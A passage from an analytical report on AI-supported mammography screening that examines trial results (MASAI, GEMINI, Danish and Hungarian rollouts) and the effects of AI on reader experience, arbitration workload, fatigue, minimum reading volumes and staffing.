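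The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Most of the improvement came from the 76 more cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The control group probably had many similar cancers that had not been diagnosed. Some of those would be found at the next screening round or later, which would mean that AI had led to earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm. Comparing the cancers found in each group at the next round would help show how many were of each kind.

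### Why the gain is hard to explain

In the AI group, a single radiologist read most women's mammograms, and radiologists needed a minimum level of experience to read alone. They also saw risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, and were told to recall the top 1%. The control group had none of these features. The trial tested these features together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

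Removing a second reader cannot by itself find more cancers. The increase in cancers found probably came from the AI's scores, its marks and the recall instruction, and it may have hidden a loss from single reading. A third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's help, would have shown how large that loss was. Without that comparison, a service that used the scores only to reduce the number of readings, and did not show radiologists the marks, could not count on finding 29% more cancers.

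Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study that kept two readers and gave both AI support. For mammograms, cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, and the recall rate rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. This suggests that AI support can raise detection without triage, but the researchers used a matched comparison group from an earlier period, not a randomised one.

In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one radiologist with AI raised detection by only 4%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software and the way radiologists used it may explain the difference from MASAI. When only the AI flagged a mammogram in ScreenTrustCAD, a consensus meeting had to agree before the woman was recalled. In MASAI, a radiologist who found the AI's mark convincing could recall her at once. This is a plausible advantage of showing the marks during the first read, but no trial has compared the two approaches directly.

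Showing the AI's results early also carries a risk. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely too heavily on the AI once studies have shown it to be safe. Radiologists in the trial regularly read without AI because a die roll assigned them to the control list in about half of their sessions. They would not get that practice in a service that used AI for every woman.

The researchers and Miranda Gómez note that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues regard the single reading centre as the main limitation. The recall rate was also low by international standards, so the same procedure might produce a different number of false alarms elsewhere. Miranda Gómez adds that the trial did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

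Using a single type of machine may have made examinations easier for the software to process. It failed to score only 0.7% of examinations in the AI group, and the researchers had set it up to handle the additional images taken of women with breast implants. In the London study, Google's system could not process 8.7% of examinations.

### Who reads alone in the Capital Region of Denmark

Lund University quotes Lång as saying that many Swedish regions have started introducing AI-supported screening. The Capital Region of Denmark did so before the trial had any results. Its screening programme covers about 220,000 women aged 50 to 69.

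Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. At first, examinations with a Transpara score of up to 5 went to one radiologist. In May 2022, the region raised the limit to 7, still more cautious than MASAI's limit of 9. One of 19 senior, full-time breast radiologists reads each of these examinations. Two radiologists read each remaining examination, aided by the AI's marks but without seeing each other's opinions.

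Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, calls the AI the "first reader" of low-score mammograms and the radiologist the second in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026). In this report's terms, the procedure is still triage to single reading, because the AI's score decides how many people read the mammogram. But the low score does count as an opinion in that the case goes onto a list for consensus if the radiologist disagrees with it.

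According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, when two radiologists disagree or a radiologist disagrees with the AI, two radiologists discuss the case or bring in a third experienced colleague. A radiologist always makes the final decision, and no score leads to recall automatically.

For women with low scores, the AI has rated the examination as probably normal, so a disagreement can arise only if the single radiologist finds something suspicious. The consensus discussion can therefore prevent an unnecessary recall but, as in MASAI, cannot catch a cancer that the radiologist has overlooked.

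Between November 2021 and the end of 2022, 53,438 of the region's 79,270 examinations (67%) were each read by only one radiologist. The service recalled 215 of these women (0.40%), and 14 had cancer. Among women with higher scores, it recalled 6.65%.

All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous examination. The AI did not have the earlier images, so it could not detect these differences. The service found about one cancer per 3,800 low-score examinations. MASAI found about one per 5,000 in the corresponding group, which had scores of 1 to 7.

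### The Danish results before and after AI

Lauritzen and colleagues compared women screened in the 13 months before the change with women screened in the 11 months after it.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |
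| Invasive cancers of 1 centimetre or less | 36.6% | 44.9% |
| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |

Radiologists did 33.5% fewer ordinary reads. This figure excludes arbitration, unlike MASAI's 44%. The comparison does not show whether the number of disputed cases changed.

Fewer recalls also save time. Vejborg estimates that a diagnostic appointment, with a clinical examination, ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy, takes as long as 30 to 50 single reads. In MASAI, the AI group had 83 more recalls than the control group. At Vejborg's rate, those extra recalls would have taken as much time as 2,500 to 4,200 of the 48,444 reads saved.

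Whether the AI caused the changes in Denmark is much less certain, because the women were not randomised. The size of the fall in recalls also depends heavily on which earlier period is used for comparison. In Vejborg's figures, the region recalled 2.5% of women in the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020. The rate then rose to 3.09% in the months before the AI was introduced, so the later fall to 2.46% may partly reflect a return to normal.

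The group screened after the change had also waited longer since their last screening. The median gap was 993 days, up 18% from 845 days before the change. Cancer detection also rose by 18%, but radiologists would probably have found more cancers in the second group even without AI, because tumours had more time to develop.

To check this, Vejborg compares women who had waited about equally long.

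| Time since last screening | Cancers per 1,000 before AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 to 2.33 years | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 2.33 to 2.66 years | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 2.66 to 3.00 years | 6.6 | 7.7 |

Detection was higher with AI in every row, so the longer wait may not explain the whole increase, but only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. With AI, detection was highest among the women who had waited the least, the opposite of what one would expect if only the wait mattered. The region gave priority to women who had already had breast cancer, so those it screened soonest may have been at higher risk. Women with previous breast cancer made up nearly the same share of both groups overall, but they may have been spread differently across the rows.

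The AI helping radiologists to notice cancers earlier would explain the rise in small cancers better than a longer wait, which should produce larger tumours.

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports further criticism from the radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald. They considered the minimum follow-up of 180 days too short to show how many cancers the service had missed. They also noted that, as in MASAI, a larger share of the cancers found with AI were in situ, so finding more cancers might not reduce interval cancers or improve women's health. In the same article, Lauritzen and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the reading procedure, the radiologists and how they use the AI.

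A later study by Lauritzen and colleagues, probably of the same programme, had a longer follow-up and covered 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. After AI was introduced, cancer detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000 and the number of reads fell by 36%. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, so interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers diagnosed.

That last figure is 100% minus sensitivity, so it is not separate evidence of a benefit. Both results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The published rates imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened in both periods. Their share fell because the service found more cancers at screening.

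The cancers found with AI were also more often of slower-growing types. Finding these earlier would not necessarily prevent many interval cancers, which tend to grow quickly. Because women were not randomly assigned to screening with AI, those screened with it may also have had more cancers to find.

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. The Capital Region also used that version at first but had moved to version 2.1 by February 2026. Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them and compare the scores with the women's known diagnoses. These comparisons can show whether a new version sends the right women's mammograms to two readers, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores and marks.

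## How experience and caseload affect the readers who decide

In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone, but the trial did not compare them with less experienced readers. Most evidence on experience and caseload comes from services where both readers are human.

### Seniority and agreement

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 examinations at a screening service in north-east Scotland between 2015 and 2020. Eleven readers with 1 to 20 years' experience worked in 81 pairings, with each order of the same two readers counted separately. The second reader started without the first reader's opinion but could choose to look at it. If the two disagreed, a third reader with at least two years' experience decided.

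The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Chance agreement is high in screening because nearly all mammograms look normal. Two readers who each flagged a random 5% of mammograms would still agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 for two readers who flag at random and 1 for two who always agree.

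Agreement within the Scottish pairs averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced of the two than when the second reader was. The correlation between agreement and the gap in experience was −0.40, so the gap accounts for about 16% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

Agreement depended on which of the two people read first, which a difference in skill alone would not explain. This suggests that junior second readers look at a senior colleague's opinion and follow it. However, the records did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and with only 11 readers, a few individuals could have produced much of the pattern.

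Pairs who agreed less also made more work for the arbitrator. A pair with a kappa of 0.4 sent 36 more cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.8. The formula gives almost the same difference, 38, for two readers who each flag 5% of cases.

Recall and cancer detection rates did not differ clearly between reader pairs with high and low agreement. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers had no data on interval cancers. If a senior reader overlooked a cancer and a junior colleague then cleared the same mammogram, that cancer would not appear in their figures.

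An AI second reader's agreement with the first reader is at the bottom of the Scottish range. The counts that Warren and colleagues published for their first London centre imply a kappa of about 0.6 between the two human readers and about 0.2 between the first reader and the AI. Unblinded reading probably raised the kappa between the human readers.

### The place a new reader would lose

The Scottish researchers suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers. New readers would then see how a more experienced colleague judged each mammogram, and that colleague's opinion would already be on record if the new reader missed something.

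The suggestion conflicts with Cooper and colleagues, who recommend blinded reading where a service uses arbitration. A new reader who copies the first opinion learns from it but adds little as an independent check.

If an AI becomes the second reader, this training position disappears. A new reader would have to read first, without a senior colleague's opinion to learn from or a senior colleague to read the same images afterwards. Arbitrators would see the case only if the new reader or the AI flagged it.

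Not every service has beginners read second. In Cooper and colleagues' analysis of English data, which excluded trainees, second readers performed better than first readers whether or not they were blinded. This suggests that senior staff often read second. Where they do, replacing the second reader with AI keeps the junior reader's role but removes the experienced colleague who checked their work.

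The value of that check depends on who does it. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study from 2009, examined film mammograms read by eight radiologists. Double reading found 37 cancers that the first reader had missed, and two specialised breast radiologists accounted for 25 of them. The sensitivity of double reading ranged from 62% to 77%, depending on the radiologist.

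An AI could replace much of this safety net, even for a weak first reader. In London, either the first reader or the AI flagged nearly all the cancers that the service had originally found. But those first readers were qualified staff who had expected a colleague to read after them. Coolen and colleagues, who measured what a second reader adds in the Netherlands, caution that radiologists might read differently without one.

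The Danish researchers prefer to have the AI read first, which would leave the second read to a person. A beginner in that role who could see the AI's opinion would be learning from software. The Scottish researchers cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which wrong AI suggestions misled readers at every level of experience, and the least experienced most. A service could avoid this by hiding the AI's result until the beginner had decided, or by having beginners read alongside a senior colleague without counting the beginners' opinions. The second option would use some of the time the AI saves.

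### One arbitrator or several

English services vary in how many people arbitrate. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a large trial of reading order in 46 centres, of which 13 used a single third reader to arbitrate and 33 used a group of two or more. The trial did not compare the two arrangements, and no direct comparison has been found.

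A group of arbitrators could correct one person's blind spots. But if junior members defer to senior ones in discussion, as they seem to when reading second, the group could amount to a single opinion. The London arbitrators always worked in pairs, so their results may not apply to centres that use one person.

In Southern Denmark, the arbitrator can be someone who has already read the case. With AI as second reader, that arbitrator would be the only person who had read the mammogram, and would be reviewing their own decision with no one to explain the AI's. A third reader who had not seen the case would avoid this, but a small service may not have one available.

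### Long lists and fatigue

An AI second reader adds arbitrations, so arbitrator fatigue is a concern. The CO-OPS trial of reading order tested a similar concern about ordinary reading. In laboratory experiments, people who search for rare targets often miss more of them as time passes. If that happened in screening, two readers who went through a list in the same order would both be least alert when reading the same women's mammograms.

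Taylor-Phillips and colleagues randomised batches of about 35 women's mammograms to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. Reading in opposite orders was meant to ensure that one reader would be fresh for each woman. The trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
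| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) helped explain why in a later analysis of the same data, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They followed first readers through as many as 200 examinations without a break of 20 minutes or more. The readers' cancer detection did not fall, but their recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Their time per examination also fell, from 74 seconds at the start to 55 by the 200th.

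The researchers think that readers become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on. In England, almost none of the women whom readers stopped recalling had cancer, so accuracy improved. The researchers also discuss a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which found a similar fall in false alarms but also a small drop in cancers detected, about 0.2 per 1,000 women over the first 100 examinations.

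These results suggest that arbitrators are unlikely to have a problem with simple tiredness, because their lists are short. The median centre in CO-OPS screened about 25,500 women in a year. At the rates in Warren and colleagues' first London centre, a service of that size would arbitrate about 19 cases a week with two human readers and 46 with AI. At the rates in the second centre, where every flag goes to arbitration, it would arbitrate about 55 with two human readers and 68 with AI. Even the highest of these weekly totals would fill no more than two ordinary batches.

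A growing reluctance to recall could matter more. Ordinary readers can become stricter and miss few extra cancers, since most of what they dismiss is harmless. Arbitrators see only cases that a reader or the AI has already flagged, so a larger share of what they dismiss is cancer. If they also became stricter towards the end of a list, the order of cases could affect which women they recalled. CO-OPS doesn't show whether arbitrators become stricter, because the later analysis used only first readers' decisions.

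Working conditions differ too. Readers in CO-OPS set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The researchers suggest this may explain why their detection held up. Two people who arbitrate together have to fit around each other's schedules and may be interrupted more often.

### Lists with few cancers

The share of women with cancer on a reading list can change how readers judge the mammograms. The Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in which half of the women had cancer, shows how large the effect can be. The table compares the radiologists' decisions in the experiment with the original screening decisions on the same mammograms.

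| | Original screening | Experiment without AI | Experiment with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 34% | 59% | 46% |
| Sensitivity of the flags | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| Specificity of the flags | 96% | 67% | 85% |
| Recalled after consensus | 31% | 57% | 44% |

The first two columns show the effect of the unusual list, with specificity falling from 96% to 67%. Different people did the reading, which could explain some of that fall but hardly all of it.

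An AI second reader would have the opposite effect, giving arbitrators lists with a smaller share of cancers. The size of the change depends on the arbitration rule. At the second London centre, which sends every flagged case to arbitration, women with cancer made up 8.3% of arbitrated cases with two human readers and 7.8% with AI. That difference seems too small to change arbitrators' habits.

The fall is steeper where only discordant cases go to arbitration, because the cases on which both readers agree contain most of the cancers. In the Stockholm trial, 2.8% of the cases on which the two radiologists disagreed turned out to be cancer. If each radiologist accounted for half of the cases that only one of them flagged, the counts that Dembrower and colleagues published give a rough estimate of 1.7% for disagreements between one radiologist and the AI. An arbitrator would then see one cancer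 in about 60 cases instead of one in 36, and might well become quicker to dismiss a flag.

The Swedish experiment is weak evidence of how arbitrators would respond, because its consensus discussions were so unlike real ones. Without AI, the radiologists dismissed 13 of 444 flagged cases, 11 of which were cancers. With AI, they dismissed 15 of 352, again including 11 cancers. In the Stockholm trial, by contrast, consensus meetings dismissed most flagged cases, and the great majority of those women were healthy.

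The effect of showing the AI's opinion is also hard to transfer to arbitration. The radiologists were flagging more mammograms than the AI (59% against 36%), so following it meant withdrawing flags. Arbitrators mostly see the AI's opinion when it has flagged a mammogram, so following it would mean recalling more women. In London and Stockholm, they usually decided against recall in these cases.

In the experiment, the radiologist who read second withdrew 41% of her flags after seeing the AI's results, while the two who shared the first reading withdrew 21%. Experience might explain the difference, but the paper contradicts itself about who had more. Its methods section lists more than five years' experience for the second reader and more than ten for the other two, while a note to one of its tables describes the second reader as the more experienced.

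When AI triages exams to single reading, the share of cancers among the exams matters for ordinary readers as well as arbitrators, because they learn from the AI score how likely cancer is. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues advise services to monitor each reader's results after introducing AI.

### Experience and workload with an AI second reader

No known study has varied the arbitrators' experience or workload while an AI acted as second reader. The 22 arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study had 3 to 36 years' experience, but the article gives no results by experience or yearly caseload.

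They may still be able to find out whether experience matters, because they recorded which pair decided each batch, and pairs were formed by who was free, not by how difficult the cases were. Comparing senior pairs with junior ones would therefore be fairer than in most services, where difficult cases tend to go to senior staff. With 22 people, though, only a large difference would be distinguishable from ordinary variation between individuals.

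The French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues had four second readers, with 3, 4, 5 and 18 years' experience. Their responses to the AI went in broadly the same direction, but the researchers say the study was too small to test the effect of experience. One reader had used the software for two years, one for less than a year, and two had never used it at work.

Without a direct test, the Scottish results are probably the best guide to the effect of experience. They suggest that seniority affects whose opinion readers follow, and therefore how many cases reach arbitration, more clearly than it affects how many cancers a service finds. A junior arbitrator might not defer to an AI as they would to a senior colleague. The London pairs overruled the AI on about three-quarters of the healthy women it had flagged, but none of those arbitrators was a beginner.

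Researchers could separate the effects of experience and caseload by giving the same AI-flagged cases to senior and junior arbitrators, in lists with different shares of cancer. They would need to include many cancers that the original readers had missed, since arbitrators in London had little trouble with the obvious ones.

### Minimum reading volumes

Most screening programmes require readers to interpret a minimum number of mammograms, on the theory that people need regular practice to recognise a rare disease. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* gives the minimum as 960 every two years in the United States, 2,000 a year in Australia and 5,000 a year in Europe.

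Caseload requirements in Europe vary. At the time of the CO-OPS trial, England required every reader to read 5,000 cases a year. European guidelines required this of only one of the two readers, according to *Screening mammography*, a study from the Capital Region of Denmark. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* cites later advice from the European Commission's guideline group to read between 3,500 and 11,000 cases a year.

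Replacing the second reader with AI would bring many readers close to or below these limits. The 360 readers in CO-OPS made about 2.4 million reads in a year, or 6,600 each. Kelly and colleagues estimated that AI would reduce ordinary reads by 46%, after allowing for examinations that the software cannot process. If the same readers shared the remaining work equally, each would read about 3,600 mammograms a year, which is below the English minimum and barely above the lower end of the European range.

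Arbitration would replace few of the lost reads. In the same estimate, AI removed 115,973 ordinary reads and added 4,668 arbitration reads, or about one for every 25 removed. Radiographers whose service does not let them arbitrate would lose ordinary reads without gaining any arbitration reads.

A service could instead give the work to fewer people. If eight readers each did 6,600 reads before the change, only five could stay above 5,000 afterwards. Those five would stay in practice, but the service would have fewer people to arbitrate, cover absences and train beginners. The service could also lower the minimum, which would be reasonable only if readers with smaller caseloads are about as accurate.

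The evidence on whether reading volume affects accuracy is mixed. *A machine learning model* lists eight studies that found no link between volume and sensitivity, five in which busier readers had higher sensitivity, and one in which the relationship was curved. The results for specificity are just as divided. Where busier readers were more accurate, the reason may be practice, or accurate readers may have been given more to read.

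Some results suggest that a moderate reduction would do little harm. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008) found no significant difference between routine readers above and below 5,000 readings a year. According to the European survey, radiologists in Norway did best at 4,000 to 10,000 a year, and their sensitivity declined above that. A reader who dropped from 12,000 to 6,000 might therefore improve, while one who dropped from 6,600 to 3,600 would end up just below the best range.

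The 2008 study also found that readers who received feedback on the women they had referred for further tests had higher specificity. Feedback may matter more for arbitrators than caseload. An arbitrator may not learn for years that they overruled a correct flag, so arbitrating more cases gives them practice at dismissing flags but little information about which dismissals were wrong.

### Practice without AI

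Readers can lose skill by reading fewer mammograms or by relying on software. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, imagine a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the AI has marked nothing, signs the report without looking closely and misses a small tumour. They call for training in how AI can mislead readers and for ways of working that preserve radiologists' own judgement. They present an argument and do not measure whether readers lose skill over time.

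The risk probably depends on when readers see the AI's result. With AI as second reader, the remaining person can judge every mammogram before seeing that result, as the Stockholm radiologists did. That person gets about half as much practice, but all of it is unaided. A service that used MASAI's procedure for every woman would give its readers almost no unaided practice.

Britain can already check for a decline through Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening, a scheme in which screening readers interpret a standard set of test mammograms each year. If readers continued to take the test without AI, a service could compare their scores from before and after it introduced the software, and could look separately at people who had trained with AI from the start. Test scores do not fully reflect how people read in a clinic, where a missed cancer has consequences, but a steady fall would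 be an early warning of a decline that could take three years to show in interval cancer figures.

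## What happens to staffing when AI takes one reader's place

Reports on AI in screening often give its staffing benefit as a single percentage, which can refer to reads avoided, staff hours saved or posts freed. A 40% fall in reads saves less than 40% of the hours if the remaining work includes more long arbitrations. The hours saved do not necessarily free a post either, because they are spread in small amounts across many people's weeks.

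### From reads to posts

Most studies count reads, as MASAI did for its 44% reduction. That trial assumed a rate of 50 reads an hour. At that rate, a rough estimate is that the United Kingdom would save 40,000 hours of reading a year if AI took over the second read of all its 2 million or so yearly examinations. This equals the full-time work of about 21 people, before subtracting any work the AI adds.

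The real number could be higher, because readers take breaks and have other tasks between lists. Capio S:t Göran in Stockholm expected replacing one reader with AI to free one radiologist for diagnostic work. The hospital was screening about 35,500 women a year, and the conversion gives only 0.4 of a post for that number. If British services also freed one person for every 35,500 second reads, they would gain about 56 posts.

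Britain's Department of Health and Social Care thinks AI could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists to see more patients, according to IET's *NHS launches major trial to test AI in early breast cancer detection*. That is plausible if it means hundreds of people will each spend less time reading. The 360 readers in the CO-OPS trial each made about 6,600 reads a year, which is 132 hours' work at 50 reads an hour. Halving this would save each reader less than an hour and a half a week. For AI to free up hundreds of full-time posts, reads would have to take many times longer than the 25 to 74 seconds that British studies have measured.

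An hour and a half a week can still be useful, but only if a service can combine it into whole sessions. A radiologist who reads for 20 minutes less each day can't use that time to run a clinic.

### Seventeen ways to use the same AI

The GEMINI study in north-east Scotland shows how much the saving depends on the procedure. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women in 2023, with a third person to settle disagreements. None of them saw the output of the AI, Kheiron's Mia. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers reviewed her case with the AI's marks visible. They were drawn from a pool of five people with at least five years' experience.

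The usual procedure found 106 cancers, and the 1,345 additional reviews found 11 more. Seven of the 11 were invasive, and three of the four in situ cancers were high-grade. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, where the third reader had decided against recall.

The researchers also used the AI's recorded results to simulate services with fewer human reads. In these simulations, the AI replaced the second reader only if its result matched the first reader's. In a more cautious version, it did so only if both results were clear. The researchers call this "triage", but unlike in MASAI's procedure, the AI's result counts as a read.

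In the Scottish simulation, a second person read the mammogram if the AI and the first reader disagreed, and the case went to arbitration only if the two people disagreed. The London study by Warren and colleagues sent disagreements between the AI and the first reader straight to an arbitration pair. The Scottish approach settles many of these disagreements with one ordinary read, so fewer cases need arbitration. The simulation also needed no invented arbitration decisions, because a second person had already read every mammogram.

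The researchers assessed 17 procedures, and the table shows five of them. All changes are relative to ordinary double reading, and the figures in the last column are based on the assumption that one person does each additional review.

| Procedure | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, plus a review of cases that only the AI flags (used live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
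| The same with a stricter threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces the second reader if it agrees with the first | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI replaces the second reader if both clear the mammogram | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| The previous row, plus a review of cases that only the AI flags | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

Recalls are lower in the fourth row because no second person sees the mammograms that the first reader and the AI have both cleared. When two people read every mammogram, some of these led to a recall because the second reader raised a false alarm. The last row shows the procedure that the researchers chose in advance as their main one, which combines this saving with the additional reviews.

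The 31% saving in that row assumes a single arbitrator for the additional reviews. With two, it falls to 25%, and with three, to 19%. The panels that found the 11 cancers had two or three members, so the highest figure assumes a smaller panel than the one the study tested. University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* nevertheless reports a potential cut of over 30% in healthcare workers' "workload", although that figure is the most favourable of the three and counts only reads, not other work.

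The saving with larger panels is greater when measured in hours rather than reads, because most of the reviews were quick. A member of the team timed them with a stopwatch, and 63% took no more than 30 seconds. If each review took the midpoint of its time band, the reviews lasted about 12 hours in total, or 35 staff hours with three people present. The reads the AI replaced would have taken about 100 hours at 45 seconds each, the middle of the centre's usual range. With three arbitrators, the net saving is therefore about 65 hours, or 24% of reading time, compared with 19% when counting reads. This estimate is rough and leaves out the time needed to bring the three people together.

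The Scottish results also do not yet cover interval cancers, because the three-year follow-up is not complete. Every woman still had two human readers, so the savings are simulated on the assumption that people would read just as well with a different workload.

### How staffing set the threshold in Hungary

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening provider, had already introduced an earlier version of Mia for additional reviews at four sites. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron. Two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and a senior radiologist reviewed any case they had cleared but the AI had flagged. This procedure cannot save work, but it shows what a service does when the AI flags more cases than its staff can handle.

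| | Extended pilot, 2021 | Routine use, July 2022 to January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that the AI processed | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Cases for additional review | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Senior radiologists who reviewed each case | 3 | 1 |
| Additional recalls | 22 | 48 |
| Additional cancers | 13 (1.4 per 1,000) | 11 (0.7 per 1,000) |

Across both periods, the reviews found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. Before routine use began, the provider tightened the AI's threshold to fit its own capacity. At the pilot's rate, the AI would have sent about 1,790 cases for review in the second period instead of 1,186, so the number of available radiologists determined whether anyone reviewed the other 600 or so.

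Those unseen cases probably included few cancers that a reviewer would have caught. Ng and colleagues calculated that an even stricter threshold would have cut additional reviews in the pilot from 11.2% to 3.0% of examinations, and that those reviews would still have found 11 of the 13 cancers. The threshold in routine use was between the pilot's and this stricter one, so the change in threshold alone would have led reviewers to miss at most two of the 13.

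The number of additional cancers per 1,000 women nevertheless fell by half. Chance may explain some of that, and the ordinary readers also found slightly more cancers in the second period, which left fewer for the reviewers to find. The provider had also cut the number of reviewers per case from three to one. In the pilot, 13 of the 22 women recalled after a review had cancer, compared with 11 of the 48 in routine use. Three reviewers may have chosen better than one. If so, the staffing limit affected the quality of the reviews as well as their number.

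Ng and colleagues reported an additional reading workload of 4% to 6%, counting each review as one read. In the extended pilot, the same three radiologists each read all 1,024 cases sent for additional review, so the actual increase was 3,072 reads, or about 17%. Each of the three already read about 25,000 mammograms a year, twice as many as their colleagues.

### Work that offsets the saving

A service that gives one reading place to AI takes on several kinds of work that a count of avoided reads can leave out.

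| Added work | Size in a study |
|---|---|
| More arbitration | 142% and 22% more cases at the two London centres |
| Double reading of examinations that the AI cannot process | 10.4% of examinations in GEMINI, about 2% in Hungary |
| Clinics for additional recalls | 55 women in GEMINI, from the reviews of AI flags |
| Calibrating the threshold | 10,000 past cases for each London centre |
| Monitoring after equipment changes | Thresholds raised after about two weeks in the live test by Kelly and colleagues |
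| Cover when the software or its connections fail | Images from 4,992 women never reached the AI in GEMINI |

The last three rows give cases or events because these studies did not report the staff hours involved.

Examinations that the AI does not read reduce the saving. In GEMINI, the software could not process 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use, such as those without exactly the four standard images. The published savings exclude these women. Including them would lower the 31% saving to about 28%, and the 19% saving for three arbitrators to about 17%. Kheiron's software rejected far fewer examinations in Hungary, so a service can't assume that its rejection rate will match another country's.

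The failure in the table's last row was much larger. An old coding error ended the radiographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the AI did not receive the images of 29% of the women. No one's care suffered, because two people read every mammogram anyway. In a service that no longer had second readers, staff would have had to do nearly 5,000 more reads. Averaged over all these women, the saving would have been about 20% with one arbitrator and 12% with three.

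Covering for AI failures takes few hours but limits how far a service can cut its staff. A service that screens 25,500 women a year would need about 490 second reads, or some ten hours' work, to cover a week without AI. The readers must be available at short notice and still be in practice. If they have moved to another hospital or no longer meet the minimum caseload, the women have to wait for their results.

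Recalls can take more time than the arbitration that leads to them. In a Danish estimate by Vejborg, one diagnostic appointment takes as much time as 30 to 50 single reads. At that rate, the 55 additional recalls in GEMINI would have taken as much time as 1,650 to 2,750 reads, more than the 1,345 cases that the senior readers reviewed to select them.

Calibration can also take more time than a service has. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before GEMINI started, but the team did not have time and used thresholds from an earlier study at the same centre. The AI then flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in the older data, a difference of about 170 flags among the 10,889 women. A software update on the X-ray machines or ordinary variation may explain the increase.

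The hospital also postponed all changes to its X-ray machines and their software during the study, because earlier work there had shown that such changes affect the AI. A routine service can't put off upgrades indefinitely. After each one, staff who understand both the software and the screening data may need to check the threshold again.

### Who gains the hours and who loses them

When AI replaces one reader, the new work often falls to different people from those who have fewer scans to read. In GEMINI, five senior readers shared a total of 2,690 to 4,035 individual reviews, or roughly 540 to 810 each, over about seven months. The simulated savings in reading would have gone to whoever did the second reads.

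In Britain, the division can also fall between professions, because some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate.

Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, and radiographers and radiologists each do half of the second reads. AI then takes over all the second reads, and arbitrations rise from 3.9% to 9.4% of women, as at the first London centre. Radiologists would have to do about 550 more arbitrations. The table assumes 50 reads an hour.

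| | Radiographers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved on second reads | 100 | 100 |
| Hours added if an arbitration takes the staff time of 5 reads | 0 | 55 |
| Net saving | 100 | 45 |
| Hours added if an arbitration takes the staff time of 10 reads | 0 | 110 |
| Net saving | 100 | −10 |

In the second case, the service saves 90 hours overall, but its radiologists have more work than before. Radiographers could use the 100 hours they save to take more mammograms, which would help a service that is short of radiographers but not one limited by how many diagnostic clinics its radiologists can run.

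National policy already allows qualified radiographers to arbitrate, and letting them do so would spread the added work more evenly. A service that wants AI to reduce its radiologists' workload may therefore gain as much from changing its arbitration policy as from setting a better threshold.

The balance also depends on who reads second. If radiologists did all the second reads in the example, they would save 200 hours of reading and spend at most 110 more on arbitration, while the radiographers' workload would stay the same.

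### The EDITH trial

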